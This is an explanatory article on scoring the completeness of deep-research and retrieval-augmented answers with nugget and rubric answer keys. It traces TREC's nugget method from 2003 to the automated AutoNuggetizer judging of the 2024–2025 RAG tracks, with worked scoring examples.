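# Measuring the completeness of deep-research answers with nuggets and rubrics

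## What a completeness score measures

A deep-research agent is a language-model system that takes a question, finds and reads many sources, and writes a long answer with citations. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025), a survey of such systems, divides the work into four parts: breaking the question into smaller queries, gathering and filtering evidence from the web and other tools, keeping a working memory of what has been found, and writing the answer. The agent can revise its plan as it reads, whereas standard retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes from passages that a search program has fetched, follows a fixed sequence of steps. People use deep-research agents for market analyses, policy briefs and similar reports.

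A completeness score measures how much of the important information a deep-research answer includes. An evaluator writes an answer key listing the points a good answer should contain. A judge, either a person or a language model, then checks the answer for each point, and the score is the share found.

Answer keys come in two main forms, nuggets and rubric criteria. In 2003, human assessors at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, began using nuggets, which are short facts that an assessor can mark as present or absent in a response. Some later evaluators write each nugget as a question with its answer. Other evaluators, including subject experts, write rubric criteria, which are requirements, often weighted, that a grader marks as met or unmet. For a question about the part African rulers played in the slave trade, one nugget is "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms".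 A rubric criterion for the same point might read "explains what the rulers received in return for captives".

### Why an omission is hard to see

Omissions are hard for readers to catch because there is no sentence to check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists questioned a small, older language model about their own papers. One scientist asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into use, and called the model's answer accurate but incomplete. The answer gave no sign that it had left out the main test, which was the source of most of the lessons for improving the array. Experts in the study worried that readers who did not know a paper would never notice that an answer had skipped an important section.

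In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to compare how well language models spot wrong items and name missing ones. They gave the models lists of words that share a meaning, with either two wrong words added or two correct ones removed, and asked for corrections. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but named only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, recovered 64% of the missing words on lists where a mechanical rule settled every case and all the candidates were shown. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists, so Chen and colleagues could not tell whether it had detected the gaps or tended to add words regardless. Short word lists are very different from research reports, but gaps in a report are probably harder to find, since nobody has the full set of candidates.

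The evidence that omissions are harder to catch than false statements comes from models, and people may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI. They caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, at roughly the same rate for omissions as for false statements. This is one study on a different task, but it suggests that human reviewers miss many errors of both kinds.

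A completeness score depends heavily on how the evaluator phrases the question. An open completeness question asks a judge how comprehensive an answer is, or what it lacks, without supplying a list. A listed check asks whether the answer contains one named point. Fox and colleagues, who study clinical notes, argue that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, whereas a named fact gives it something to look for. An answer key applies this principle by replacing the open question with many listed checks. Whoever writes the key, rather than the judge, then has the hard task of deciding what the answer should contain.

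### What the score leaves out

*Thomson* (2026) defines completeness as the degree to which a report addresses everything necessary to answer the question. This is separate from whether the report is true. Martin-Boyle and colleagues distinguish answers that are correct and complete, correct but incomplete, incorrect but complete, and both incorrect and incomplete. An incorrect but complete answer addresses every required component but gets facts wrong, so badly that nobody can use it.

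A completeness score counts only the points listed in the key. A report that contains all of them gets a perfect score even if it also contains a dozen invented statistics, each with a citation to a page that does not support it. Under the *Thomson* rules, an error lowers the score only if it contradicts a listed point, in which case the answer earns no credit for that point.

Benchmark designers measure completeness separately from other qualities. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) scores comprehensiveness, factuality (including citations) and presentation separately. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) scores comprehensiveness alongside insight, instruction following and readability. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Great Nugget Recall* that their scores measure only how many nuggets an answer contains, not citation support or fluency.

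A system can do well on one of these qualities and less well on another. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) compared nine systems. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 Deep Research came second for overall report quality, but the automated fact-checker found only 61% of its statements correct. DeepSeek's system reached 76%, with about 25 statements per report against Claude's 57. This suggests a possible trade-off between accuracy and the number of statements a report makes. The evidence is indirect because overall quality is a broader measure than completeness, but the same concern applies to completeness, since a system that says more has more chances both to cover a listed point and to be wrong.

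### The procedure in four steps

**Writing the key.** In the TREC version, as Pradeep and colleagues describe it, an assessor reads documents relevant to the question and lists the facts, or nuggets, that a good answer should include. The assessor labels each nugget vital if a good answer must contain it, or okay if it is useful but not required. Doing this by hand took about two and a half hours per question, for a list of at most 20 nuggets. Typically, the error in such a key is a missing point that its writer never thought of. Chen and colleagues report that in one production system with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions ten to one among the faults in model-written keys, though this count is observational and itself depended on a judge.

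Authors can also misjudge which points matter. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree on such labels after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If two judges agree on 80 of 100 points and chance alone would give 50 agreements, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Fox and colleagues asked two frontier models how much each of a set of clinical details mattered, and got a kappa of 0.177, barely better than chance. With a written guide to severity, two model graders reached 0.662. The two comparisons used different pairs of models and different sets of items, so the guide may not explain all of the improvement, but importance labels do need written rules.

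The judge decides whether the answer expresses the meaning of each point in the key, regardless of wording. Many evaluators allow a middle verdict for a point that the answer only partly expresses, which makes wrong verdicts more likely. In an example from Pradeep and colleagues, an answer said that African rulers sold captives for "economic benefits", and the model judge marked the nugget about firearms as partly supported. A stricter reader would have marked it as unsupported. On one set of nuggets and answers, the model judge chose the middle verdict in 18.7% of its checks and the human assessors in 6.6%.

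The simplest completeness score is nugget recall, the share of the nuggets in the answer key that the answer contains. Strict scoring gives no credit for a partly expressed nugget, so an answer that fully expresses six nuggets out of ten and half-expresses a seventh scores 0.60. *Thomson* gives half credit, which would make the score 0.65 if all ten nuggets were required. The main TREC score is strict and counts only vital nuggets. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* uses a weighted average over all criteria, Σ(weight × credit) / Σ(weight).

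Even when every verdict is correct, the score depends on which weights and which scoring rule someone chose. A single total also doesn't show which part of the subject an answer neglected. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tries to keep that information by arranging its criteria in a tree of related facts and reporting breadth (how many lines of inquiry the answer covers) separately from depth (how far it follows each one).

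A run is one system's answers to all the questions in an evaluation, and its score is usually the mean of the scores for each question. A system that scores 0.90 on one question and 0.50 on another gets the same 0.70 as a system that scores 0.70 on both, so the mean can give readers false confidence about how complete any single answer is.

Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, shows how large that error can be. It compares the rankings pair by pair. Four systems make six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five and disagree on one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Pradeep and colleagues ranked runs once with fully automatic scoring and once with nuggets that humans had edited and checked. Tau was 0.887 for whole runs, which is close agreement, but it averaged 0.490 when they ranked the systems on each question separately. They conclude that automatic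 scores can replace human ones for comparing systems but are inadequate for finding out what went wrong in a particular answer.

### A worked example

Imagine that a town council asks a deep-research agent what it should know before it replaces the town's lead water pipes. The evaluator's key has ten points. Six are vital:

- lead harms children's development
- how to find out which houses have lead pipes
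- what replacement costs
- who pays for the stretch of pipe on private land
- the digging can raise lead levels for a time
- residents need filters in the meantime

The other four are okay: when the town laid the pipes, what neighbouring towns did, which materials can replace lead, and how long the work takes.

The agent's answer contains seven of the ten points, three okay and four vital. It omits who pays for private pipe and the rise in lead levels during the work. It scores 7/10 = 0.70 over all ten points and 4/6 = 0.67 over the vital points alone.

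Other scoring rules give different results from the same judge's verdicts. With a weight of three for each vital point and one for each okay point, the score is 15/22 = 0.68. The *Thomson* formula counts an okay point in the denominator only to the extent that the answer earns credit for it, so leaving one out doesn't lower the score. That gives (4 + 3) / (6 + 3) = 0.78.

Suppose whoever wrote the key overlooked that brass taps and soldered joints inside a house can keep releasing lead after the town has replaced the pipe outside. A council that doesn't know this may tell residents their water is safe when it isn't. The agent's answer also omits the point, but its score stays at 0.70 because the key doesn't include it. If the point is then added to the key as an eleventh, vital one, every score drops.

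| Scoring rule | Original key | Key with the overlooked point |
|---|---|---|
| All points | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| Vital points only | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Vital points weighted three to one | 15/22 = 0.68 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| *Thomson* formula | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

Another answer with the same seven points plus the warning about taps would also have scored 0.70 on the original key, even though the warning would have kept the council from a serious mistake. On the corrected key, that answer scores 8/11 = 0.73 overall and 5/7 = 0.71 on the vital points.

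### Covering the key and covering the subject

The score is the share of the key that the answer covers, but the council wants to know what share of the subject it covers. The two are equal when the key lists everything important and nothing else, and inspecting the key alone cannot establish that it does. Chen and colleagues make the general argument that even a reviewer who can perfectly judge any candidate point that comes to mind cannot certify a list as complete without either going through every possible candidate or knowing in advance how many belong. A good reviewer can still notice a particular gap, as the lead-pipe key's writer eventually did, but a lack of reported gaps is weak evidence that none remain.

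A key can also include more than the subject requires. Fox and colleagues built theirs from everything a medical consultation established, and they acknowledge that a concise clinical note can legitimately leave some of it out. An answer that scores poorly against such a key may still be useful to its reader.

An incomplete key can still give a fair estimate of coverage, much as an exam can test a syllabus without asking about all of it, provided that answers include the unlisted points about as often as the listed ones. This is doubtful when the key's writer and the agent use the same easily found sources, because they will then tend to miss the same points. If both had read only the town's own leaflets about its pipes, neither would have mentioned the taps, and an answer could have scored 1.00 without them.

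## Nugget scoring by human assessors in TREC question answering

NIST, the US standards institute, runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). In 2003, 93 groups from 22 countries took part, according to NIST's *Proceedings 2003*. Its question-answering track had begun in 1999 with questions like "How many calories are there in a Big Mac?", which an assessor can mark right or wrong. In 2003 the track added 50 definition questions, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" and "What is a golden parachute?". The organisers imagined an adult who had come across the name or phrase in a US newspaper and wanted to know more. A good answer collects facts from several articles, and most answers include some of the important facts and miss others, so the organisers needed a way to give partial credit.

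NIST worked out its method in a small pilot with 25 questions and eight runs, which Voorhees describes in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* sets out the full procedure, which stayed the same from 2003 to 2004.

### The assessor's two passes

In the first pass, the assessor wrote the answer key. NIST put the text of every system's response to a question into one list and removed any sign of which system had written what (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006, *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*). The assessor wrote down nuggets from this list and from their own searches of the news collection, then marked each one vital or okay.

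In the second pass, the assessor read each response in turn and marked the nuggets it contained. A nugget counted only once even if the response repeated it, and a single passage could contain several nuggets or none.

One of the pilot questions was "Who is Christopher Reeve?". The assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: Reeve's work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment. One system returned five fragments of text. Three matched nuggets on the list, two of them vital (actor and accident) and one okay (his campaigning on spinal cord injury). The other two fragments, "the name attraction" and a line about his starring in a television remake of *Rear Window*, matched nothing.

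### Turning the marks into a score

Recall here is the number of vital nuggets in the response divided by the number of vital nuggets in the key. The Reeve response has a recall of 2/3. Recall can't be the whole score because a system could get perfect recall by returning the entire news collection.

Search evaluators usually deal with this by also measuring precision, the share of what a system returned that is correct. To calculate precision here, an assessor would have to count every fact in a response, including the irrelevant ones. NIST's assessors tried this before the pilot and found it unworkable. Voorhees gives the example of the *Rear Window* fragment, which mentions a star, a day, a television network and a remake but has no clear number of separate facts.

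Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute, an idea she took from the evaluation of summaries. Each nugget in the response, vital or okay, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. A response that fits within its allowance has a precision of 1. For a longer response, the formula is

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

which simplifies to allowance / length. A response twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5.

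The Reeve response shows how rough this measure of precision is. Its three nuggets give it an allowance of 300 characters and it uses only about 170, so its precision is 1 even though two of its five fragments are useless. Voorhees meant okay nuggets to be neutral, but they are only approximately so. If a response is already over its allowance, an okay nugget that takes 40 characters to express adds 100 to the allowance and so raises the precision.

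The F measure then combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low. Beta (β) sets how many times more important recall is than precision. TREC set it to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in 2004 and 2005. Voorhees calls the value of 5 arbitrary, although it reflected the weight assessors gave to content and her own doubts about using length as a proxy for precision. With β = 5, the Reeve response scores 26 × 1 × 0.67 / (25 + 0.67) = 0.68.

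The 2004 overview loosely defines recall as matched nuggets divided by vital nuggets. The pilot paper and Lin and Demner-Fushman's statement of the official formula both make clear that the numerator also counts only vital nuggets. Otherwise, an answer with enough okay nuggets could have a recall above 1.

### How beta sets the price of length

Suppose an answer key has five vital nuggets. Answer A contains three vital and two okay nuggets in 700 characters, and answer B contains four vital and two okay nuggets in 1,400 characters.

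| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Allowance | 500 | 600 |
| Precision | 500/700 = 0.71 | 600/1,400 = 0.43 |
| F at beta 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| F at beta 3 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| F at beta 1 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

B scores higher at both beta values that TREC used, and A scores higher if recall and precision count equally. The two answers tie at a beta of about 1.5.

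Beta therefore sets how much longer an answer with one extra vital nugget can be before it loses its scoring advantage. If A stays as it is, B can grow to 1,090 characters at beta 1 before their scores are equal. The limit is 3,090 characters at beta 3 and 7,090 at beta 5. Under the 2003 rules, a system could thus write ten times as much as its rival to include one more vital nugget out of five and still get the same score.

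The same thing happened with real systems. In the pilot, the best run at beta 5 averaged 936 characters per answer, but at lower values of beta a run averaging 165 ranked first. *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004) describes another case, from the 2003 track. The research company BBN had tried a crude baseline that returned up to 1,000 sentences mentioning the person or thing in question, with a simple filter for repetition. It scored 0.493, against a median of 0.192, and beat every run in the track except BBN's own.

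Hildebrandt and colleagues, who entered a system from MIT, scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620 characters. BBN's winning run scored 0.555 with answers averaging 2,059 characters. When the MIT team recalculated the scores with beta set to 1, the gap between the two systems almost vanished, and both beat the baseline. The team had an obvious interest in this result, since its answers were short. But its broader point that no single beta is correct seems right to me, because a student writing a term paper will accept much more reading for one extra fact than someone looking up a name on a handheld device.

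### How far assessors agree

Two assessors judged every question in the pilot. They first gave each response overall marks from 0 to 10 for content and organisation, then judged nuggets. The two assessors' overall marks ranked the eight runs in noticeably different orders, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Their nugget scores gave rankings that differed only in the order of two runs with almost equal scores, for a tau of 0.93. Voorhees attributes much of the disagreement over the overall marks to different ideas of what "organisation" meant. The nugget scores still depended on the assessor, with the best run getting 0.688 from one and 0.757 from the other.

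Eight runs are a small sample, and scores in the full track were noisier. Voorhees analyzed the 2003 results and found that, with 50 questions, two runs' scores had to differ by at least 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. Few runs differed by that much. A change of 0.1 in either direction could have placed the MIT system anywhere from fifth to eleventh. NIST responded by including more questions of this type in the 2004 test, which had 65 topics, each ending with a request for other interesting information.

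Some of the noise was plain error. Research groups sometimes submitted the same answers twice under different run names, and NIST left any difference in their scores uncorrected to see how large the errors were. Hildebrandt and colleagues report that identical runs in 2003 differed by as much as 0.043. Their own team had submitted three identical runs, and the answer to "Who is Alger Hiss?" scored 0.671 in one and zero in the other two. They counted 48 nuggets that assessors had failed to recognise consistently across the three runs, although recognising all of them would have raised the average score only to 0.327.

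In 2004, the average scores within each of the 13 pairs of identical runs differed by at most 0.012, but scores on individual questions differed more. In one pair, the averages matched to three decimal places even though ten questions had received different scores.

Other disagreements were matters of judgement. One nugget described Al Sharpton as a "Harlem civil rights leader", and the assessor rejected "New York civil rights activist" as a match. Hildebrandt and colleagues think another assessor might have accepted it. They also found nuggets that an assessor couldn't simply mark present or absent. For example, "English poet", a nugget for Alexander Pope, contains two facts, so it's unclear how to mark an answer that calls him a poet without saying he was English. Some answer keys listed nearly the same fact several times, so a system could gain or lose several points on one idea.

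### The trouble with vital and okay

The assessor's choice of which nuggets are vital has a large effect on the score and can look arbitrary. In the answer key for "What is Bausch & Lomb?", the fact that the eye-care company operated in 50 countries was labeled vital, while the location of its headquarters in Rochester, New York, was labeled only okay. Hildebrandt and colleagues would have reversed these labels.

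The formula magnifies the effect of such choices. An answer with no vital nuggets has a recall of zero and therefore an F score of zero, no matter how many okay nuggets it contains. If the key has only one vital nugget, recall can only be 0 or 1. The only vital nugget in the 2005 key for the F-16 fighter was that the first F-16s were built in 1974, so an otherwise excellent account of the aircraft would have scored zero without that date. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that 13 of 50 questions in 2003 had only one or two vital nuggets, as did 17 of 64 in 2004 and 21 of 75 in 2005.

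As a result, the median score across all runs was zero on 22 questions in 2003, 41 in 2004 and 44 in 2005. At least half the runs scored zero on each of those questions, even when their answers differed greatly.

To find out how much the results depended on the individual assessor, Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people to label every nugget from the three years as vital or okay, then rescored all the runs with each person's labels. The new rankings matched the official ones fairly well, with an average tau of 0.896 for 2003, 0.920 for 2004 and 0.884 for 2005. Researchers in the field generally aim for 0.9. The number of questions with a median of zero varied much more. For 2004, it ranged from 29 with one person's labels to 49 with another's.

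The labels therefore matter less for ranking systems than for judging how well a system answered a particular question. Even the rankings may be less stable than they look. Lin and Demner-Fushman cite a warning from Voorhees that so many zero scores leave little variation for a stability test to detect. The nine volunteers also worked quickly and only from the list of nuggets, so some of their disagreements may come from misreading terse notes that the original assessors wrote for themselves.

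### Weighting nuggets by votes

Lin and Demner-Fushman's remedy is to replace the two labels with a scale based on the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004 for evaluating summaries. In this method, people identify the separate pieces of content in a set of reference summaries, and each piece gets a weight equal to the number of people who picked it out. The few pieces that nearly everyone chose form the top of the pyramid, and the many that only one person chose form the base. A good summary should include content from the top before content from lower down.

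To build a nugget pyramid, several assessors label the same list of nuggets. A nugget's weight is the number of assessors who call it vital, divided by the highest count for any nugget in that question. Recall becomes the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of all nuggets in the key. The original TREC formula is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0. Precision and the length allowance do not change.

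The question about AARP, the American organisation for older people, shows the effect. With ten assessors, the four officially vital nuggets received weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the five okay nuggets received 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 3.9. An answer that says only that volunteers do most of AARP's work (0.2) and that it spends heavily on research and education (0.1) has an official recall of zero but a pyramid recall of 0.3/3.9 = 0.08. Recall for an answer with only the four vital nuggets drops from 1 to 3.4/3.9 = 0.87, because the okay nuggets now count towards it.

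Rankings based on the ten-person pyramid agreed better with each individual assessor's ranking than the official ranking did, with average taus of 0.936, 0.941 and 0.927 for 2003, 2004 and 2005. Part of this improvement is built in, since each assessor's own labels make up a tenth of the pyramid. A more convincing improvement is that, with enough assessors, fewer questions had a median score of zero. The number fell from 22 to 17 for 2003, from 41 to 23 for 2004 and from 44 to 27 for 2005. Adding a second assessor produced most of the gain in agreement, but the number of zero medians kept falling up to about five assessors, the number Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend.

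Voting can give too little weight to a nugget whose importance only specialists recognize. In the lead-pipe example, the warning about brass taps might matter more to the council than anything else in the report. If only one assessor in ten knew why, and all ten agreed that another point was important, the warning would get a weight of 0.1. The nugget pyramid also starts from a finished list, so extra assessors can change a nugget's weight but can't add one that the first assessor missed. Lin and Demner-Fushman accept this limitation because their procedure is quicker than the original Pyramid method.

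TREC has kept the idea of vital nuggets. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) report "vital coverage" as one of the official measures of their systems in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*.

### Early automation by word overlap

An assessor writes a key only once, but someone has to check every new answer against it, which made testing a system between campaigns laborious. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) introduced POURPRE, a program that does the checking by comparing the words and short word sequences in an answer with those in the key. ROUGE, an earlier program for scoring summaries, uses the same approach. Lin and Demner-Fushman report that POURPRE's scores correlated well with those of human assessors.

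Shared words, however, are a poor guide to whether an answer contains a nugget. One nugget in the 2003 key for shingles was that capsaicin, a compound applied to the skin, relieves the pain. The MIT system returned a sentence saying that an epilepsy drug relieves the pain of shingles. The sentence shares "relieves", "pain" and "shingles" with the nugget but is about a different drug, and the assessor rejected the match. Word matching can also miss a nugget that is present. "He speaks to reporters on her behalf" means much the same as "he is her press secretary", but the two have hardly a word in common. Pradeep and colleagues point out that an answer can contain a nugget without sharing any of its words, so the checker has to understand what it reads and draw inferences from it. Later TREC tracks use language models for this.

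## Automated nugget scoring in the TREC retrieval-augmented generation tracks

In 2024, TREC opened a track for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes from passages a search program has found. Its organisers returned to the nugget method of 2003 because language models can now do both of the assessor's jobs, writing the answer key and checking answers against it. Each year's results show how much the scores change when a model does one or both jobs.

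For the first year, the organisers took 301 queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. They wanted questions that need several facts, such as "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", and collected them in late July 2024, shortly before the deadline, so that they would be new to the systems. An answer could have at most 400 words and had to cite passages from a fixed collection of 113 million. Some groups searched this collection with their own programs, and others wrote from a list of 100 passages that the organisers supplied for each query. The groups submitted 146 runs. NIST had the resources to judge 45 of them, 31 that used the groups' own search and 14 that used the supplied lists.

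### How AutoNuggetizer works

AutoNuggetizer, the organisers' scoring program, starts from passages graded for relevance to the query, either by NIST's assessors or by UMBRELA, a program that grades with a language model. Every passage graded "related" or higher goes on to the next step.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then builds the list of nuggets, starting with an empty list and revising it as it processes more passages. It is instructed to write at most 30 distinct nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, order them from most to least important, and prefer the more interesting ones.

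In a separate step, GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" or "okay". It receives the query and up to ten nuggets at a time but not the passages, so the labels can't reflect how prominent a point was in the sources. The program then sorts the nuggets by importance and keeps the top 20. This usually cuts a few okay nuggets, but it also cuts vital ones if there are more than 20 of them.

To check an answer, GPT-4o receives the query, the answer and up to ten nuggets, and labels each nugget "support", "partial support" or "no support". The instructions forbid explanations, so anyone who doubts a label has no reasoning to inspect.

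The track has two strict scores:

all-strict = nuggets with full support / all nuggets

vital-strict = vital nuggets with full support / all vital nuggets

Pradeep and colleagues illustrate the checking with five nuggets for the query about African rulers and the slave trade:

| Nugget | Importance | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The rulers seized people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Support |
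| They went to war to take more captives | Vital | No support |
| They traded captives for firearms | Vital | Partial support |
| The trade could not have grown so large without them | Vital | Support |
| Their dealings led to more slavery within Africa | Okay | Partial support |

Two of the four vital nuggets have full support, for a vital-strict score of 2/4 = 0.50. The all-strict score is 2/5 = 0.40.

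The verdict on firearms looks too harsh in light of the whole answer, though it seemed generous for the shortened version quoted earlier. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes the full text, which lists "gold, guns, and other goods from Europe" among the rulers' economic benefits and later mentions weapons again. Most readers would probably give the nugget full credit, which would make the scores 3/4 = 0.75 and 3/5 = 0.60. One doubtful verdict can thus change a single answer's score substantially.

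The five nuggets are a sample from a list of 15, of which nine are vital. The full list contains repetition despite the instructions. One vital nugget is that the rulers waged wars to capture more slaves, and another is that they captured slaves from raids and wars, so an answer that never mentions war is likely to lose two vital points for one omission. Human-edited lists can have the same fault. The assessor's version for this query counts the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors as three separate okay nuggets, and the answer contained none of them.

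### Agreement with NIST's assessors

Pradeep and colleagues compared the fully automatic scores with human scores on 56 of the queries. For 36 of these, assessors started from a model's draft of 30 nuggets without importance labels, then added, deleted and merged nuggets while consulting the relevant passages. This took about an hour per query. For the other 20, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took two and a half hours per query. The assessor who had finalized a query's nuggets then checked the answers against them without seeing the model's judgments.

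| Human scoring that the automatic scores are compared with | Tau, vital-strict | Tau, all-strict |
|---|---|---|
| Edited keys, 36 queries | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited keys, 20 of those queries | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Handwritten keys, 20 other queries | 0.727 | 0.758 |

These taus compare rankings of whole runs. The 45 runs form 990 pairs. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.887 means that the human and automatic rankings differ on the order of about 56 pairs, and a tau of 0.727 means about 135.

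The smaller number of queries explains some of the lower agreement with handwritten keys. Cutting the edited set to 20 queries lowers tau by about 0.06, but the gap between the edited and handwritten keys is 0.16. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain the rest, since an assessor who starts from a model's draft tends to keep its choices. If they are right, the 0.887 partly measures how much of the draft the assessors kept, and the 0.727 better indicates how well the program agrees with people who work unaided. But the two groups of queries were different, so the comparison can't establish whether anchoring is responsible.

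Agreement was much lower on individual queries, because errors don't average out in a single answer. The average tau per query ranged from 0.360 to 0.539, depending on the type of key and the score. For vital-strict scores with edited keys, it was 0.490, which means the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of all pairs.

Agreement on single queries rose when people supplied the key and the model only checked answers. With edited keys, the average tau per query for the vital-strict score rose from 0.490 to 0.662. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked every answer to every query in a single list, tau rose from 0.328 to 0.599. Much of the disagreement about single answers therefore came from the key.

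This result favours having people edit the keys and a model do the checking. An assessor edits each key only once, but the amount of checking grows with the number of runs. An edited key had 14 nuggets on average, so 45 runs require more than 600 verdicts per query. GPT-4o later scored all 146 runs on all 301 queries, which comes to roughly 800,000 verdicts at about 19 nuggets per query.

### Where the verdicts differed

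Pradeep and colleagues also compared the model's judgments with the assessors' on the same nuggets and answers. With edited keys, the model and the assessors agreed on no support in 47.6% of checks and on full support in 23.8%. With handwritten keys, the figures were 54.0% and 22.1%. They rarely agreed on partial support.

The model gave full support less often than the assessors did. With edited keys, assessors gave it in 35.6% of checks, the model in 27.2%, and both in 23.8%. The model therefore withheld full support from about a third of the nuggets to which assessors had given it. Assessors agreed with about seven in eight of the model's full-support verdicts.

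Whether the model looks stricter than the assessors also depends on the scoring rule. The model labeled some nuggets as partially supported when the assessors had found them entirely absent. If partial support earned half credit, the assessors' labels would average 0.39 and the model's 0.37. The gap is wider under strict scoring, which gives no credit for partial support, because the model used that label much more often.

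Pradeep and colleagues warn that a different model or prompt might give different results. They also had only one assessor's verdicts for each answer, so they couldn't tell whether two assessors would have disagreed with each other as much as the model disagreed with an assessor.

### Longer questions in 2025

The 2025 track replaced short queries with 105 "narratives" of two or three sentences (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). An automated process turned clusters of related searches into first-person requests. In one, the writer is interested in how sport affects society through athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. The 400-word limit stayed, so answers had to cover more topics in the same length.

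Two OpenAI models split each narrative into at most ten sub-narratives, and people reviewed the lists and corrected them where necessary. The sports narrative has nine, including "athlete compensation issues" and "advancements in sports equipment". Assessors graded a passage 2 if it addressed one sub-narrative, 3 if it addressed two or three, and 4 if it addressed four or more.

AutoNuggetizer also changed so that several models from different companies proposed nuggets independently, and GPT-4.1 merged their lists and checked the answers. GPT-4.1 or an assessor also matched every nugget to a sub-narrative, creating a new sub-narrative if none fitted.

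The matching gave the track a second completeness score, sub-narrative coverage. A sub-narrative counts as covered if the answer fully expresses at least one of its nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues show how this works with five nuggets from the sports narrative:

| Nugget | Importance | Sub-narrative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial | Vital | Athlete compensation | Full support |
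| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Vital | Cultural influence | Partial support |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Business influences | Partial support |
| Sports foster social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Societal impact | Full support |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Okay | Business influences | No support |

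The answer fully expresses one of three vital nuggets, for a vital-strict score of 0.33, but it covers two of the four sub-narratives, for a coverage score of 0.50. Coverage is more lenient because one okay nugget is enough to count a whole sub-narrative as covered. It measures whether an answer touched on a part of the question, but not how thoroughly.

### The 2025 results

Groups submitted 76 runs with written answers. NIST's assessors chose 22 narratives and checked 20 of the runs on these by hand against edited keys. The best of the 20, from RMIT University, fully expressed 39% of the vital nuggets on average and covered 70% of the sub-narratives. The weakest fully expressed 6% of the vital nuggets and covered 16% of the sub-narratives.

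Upadhyay and colleagues scored the same runs in three other ways, each using models for more of the work. The table below compares the four sets of vital-strict scores. The means, pair counts and taus are calculated from the published scores of the 20 runs, which have only two decimal places, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Relevance grades | Nuggets | Checking | Mean score | Pairs of runs reversed (of 190) | Tau with human checking |
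|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Models, then assessors | Assessors | 0.25 | – | – |
| Assessors | Models, then assessors | GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 14 | 0.84 |
| Assessors | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.39 | 19 | 0.78 |
| Models | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 15 | 0.82 |

The rankings agree fairly well in every row. On individual narratives, Upadhyay and colleagues found the most scatter when models did every step and the least when GPT-4.1 only checked answers against edited keys. The pattern was similar in 2024.

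With the same edited keys, GPT-4.1 gave all 20 runs higher vital-strict scores than the assessors did, and its average was more than a third higher. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4o had scored more strictly than the assessors. The model, the questions and the breadth of the nuggets all changed between the two years, and the published figures can't separate their effects. Comparing scores from different years' judges is therefore a poor way to tell whether systems have improved.

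For sub-narrative coverage, by contrast, switching from human to model checking reduced the scatter of individual answers, but the resulting ranking of whole runs agreed less with the human ranking than when models also wrote the nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the vital-strict score depends more on the relevance grades and the nuggets, while coverage is fairly stable until a model does the checking.

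The overview also reports "weighted precision" and "weighted recall", which measure how well citations support the answer. An assessor compares each sentence with the first passage it cites, scoring full support as 1 and partial support as 0.5. Weighted precision divides the total score by the number of citations checked, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences in the answer. Weighted recall therefore does not measure missing content. The run with the best weighted recall, 0.84, expressed only 6% of the vital nuggets, while RMIT's run, which had the best vital-strict score, had a weighted recall of 0.36. The citation figures cover 17 narratives and the nugget figures 22, but a difference of that size is unlikely to come from the choice of narratives.

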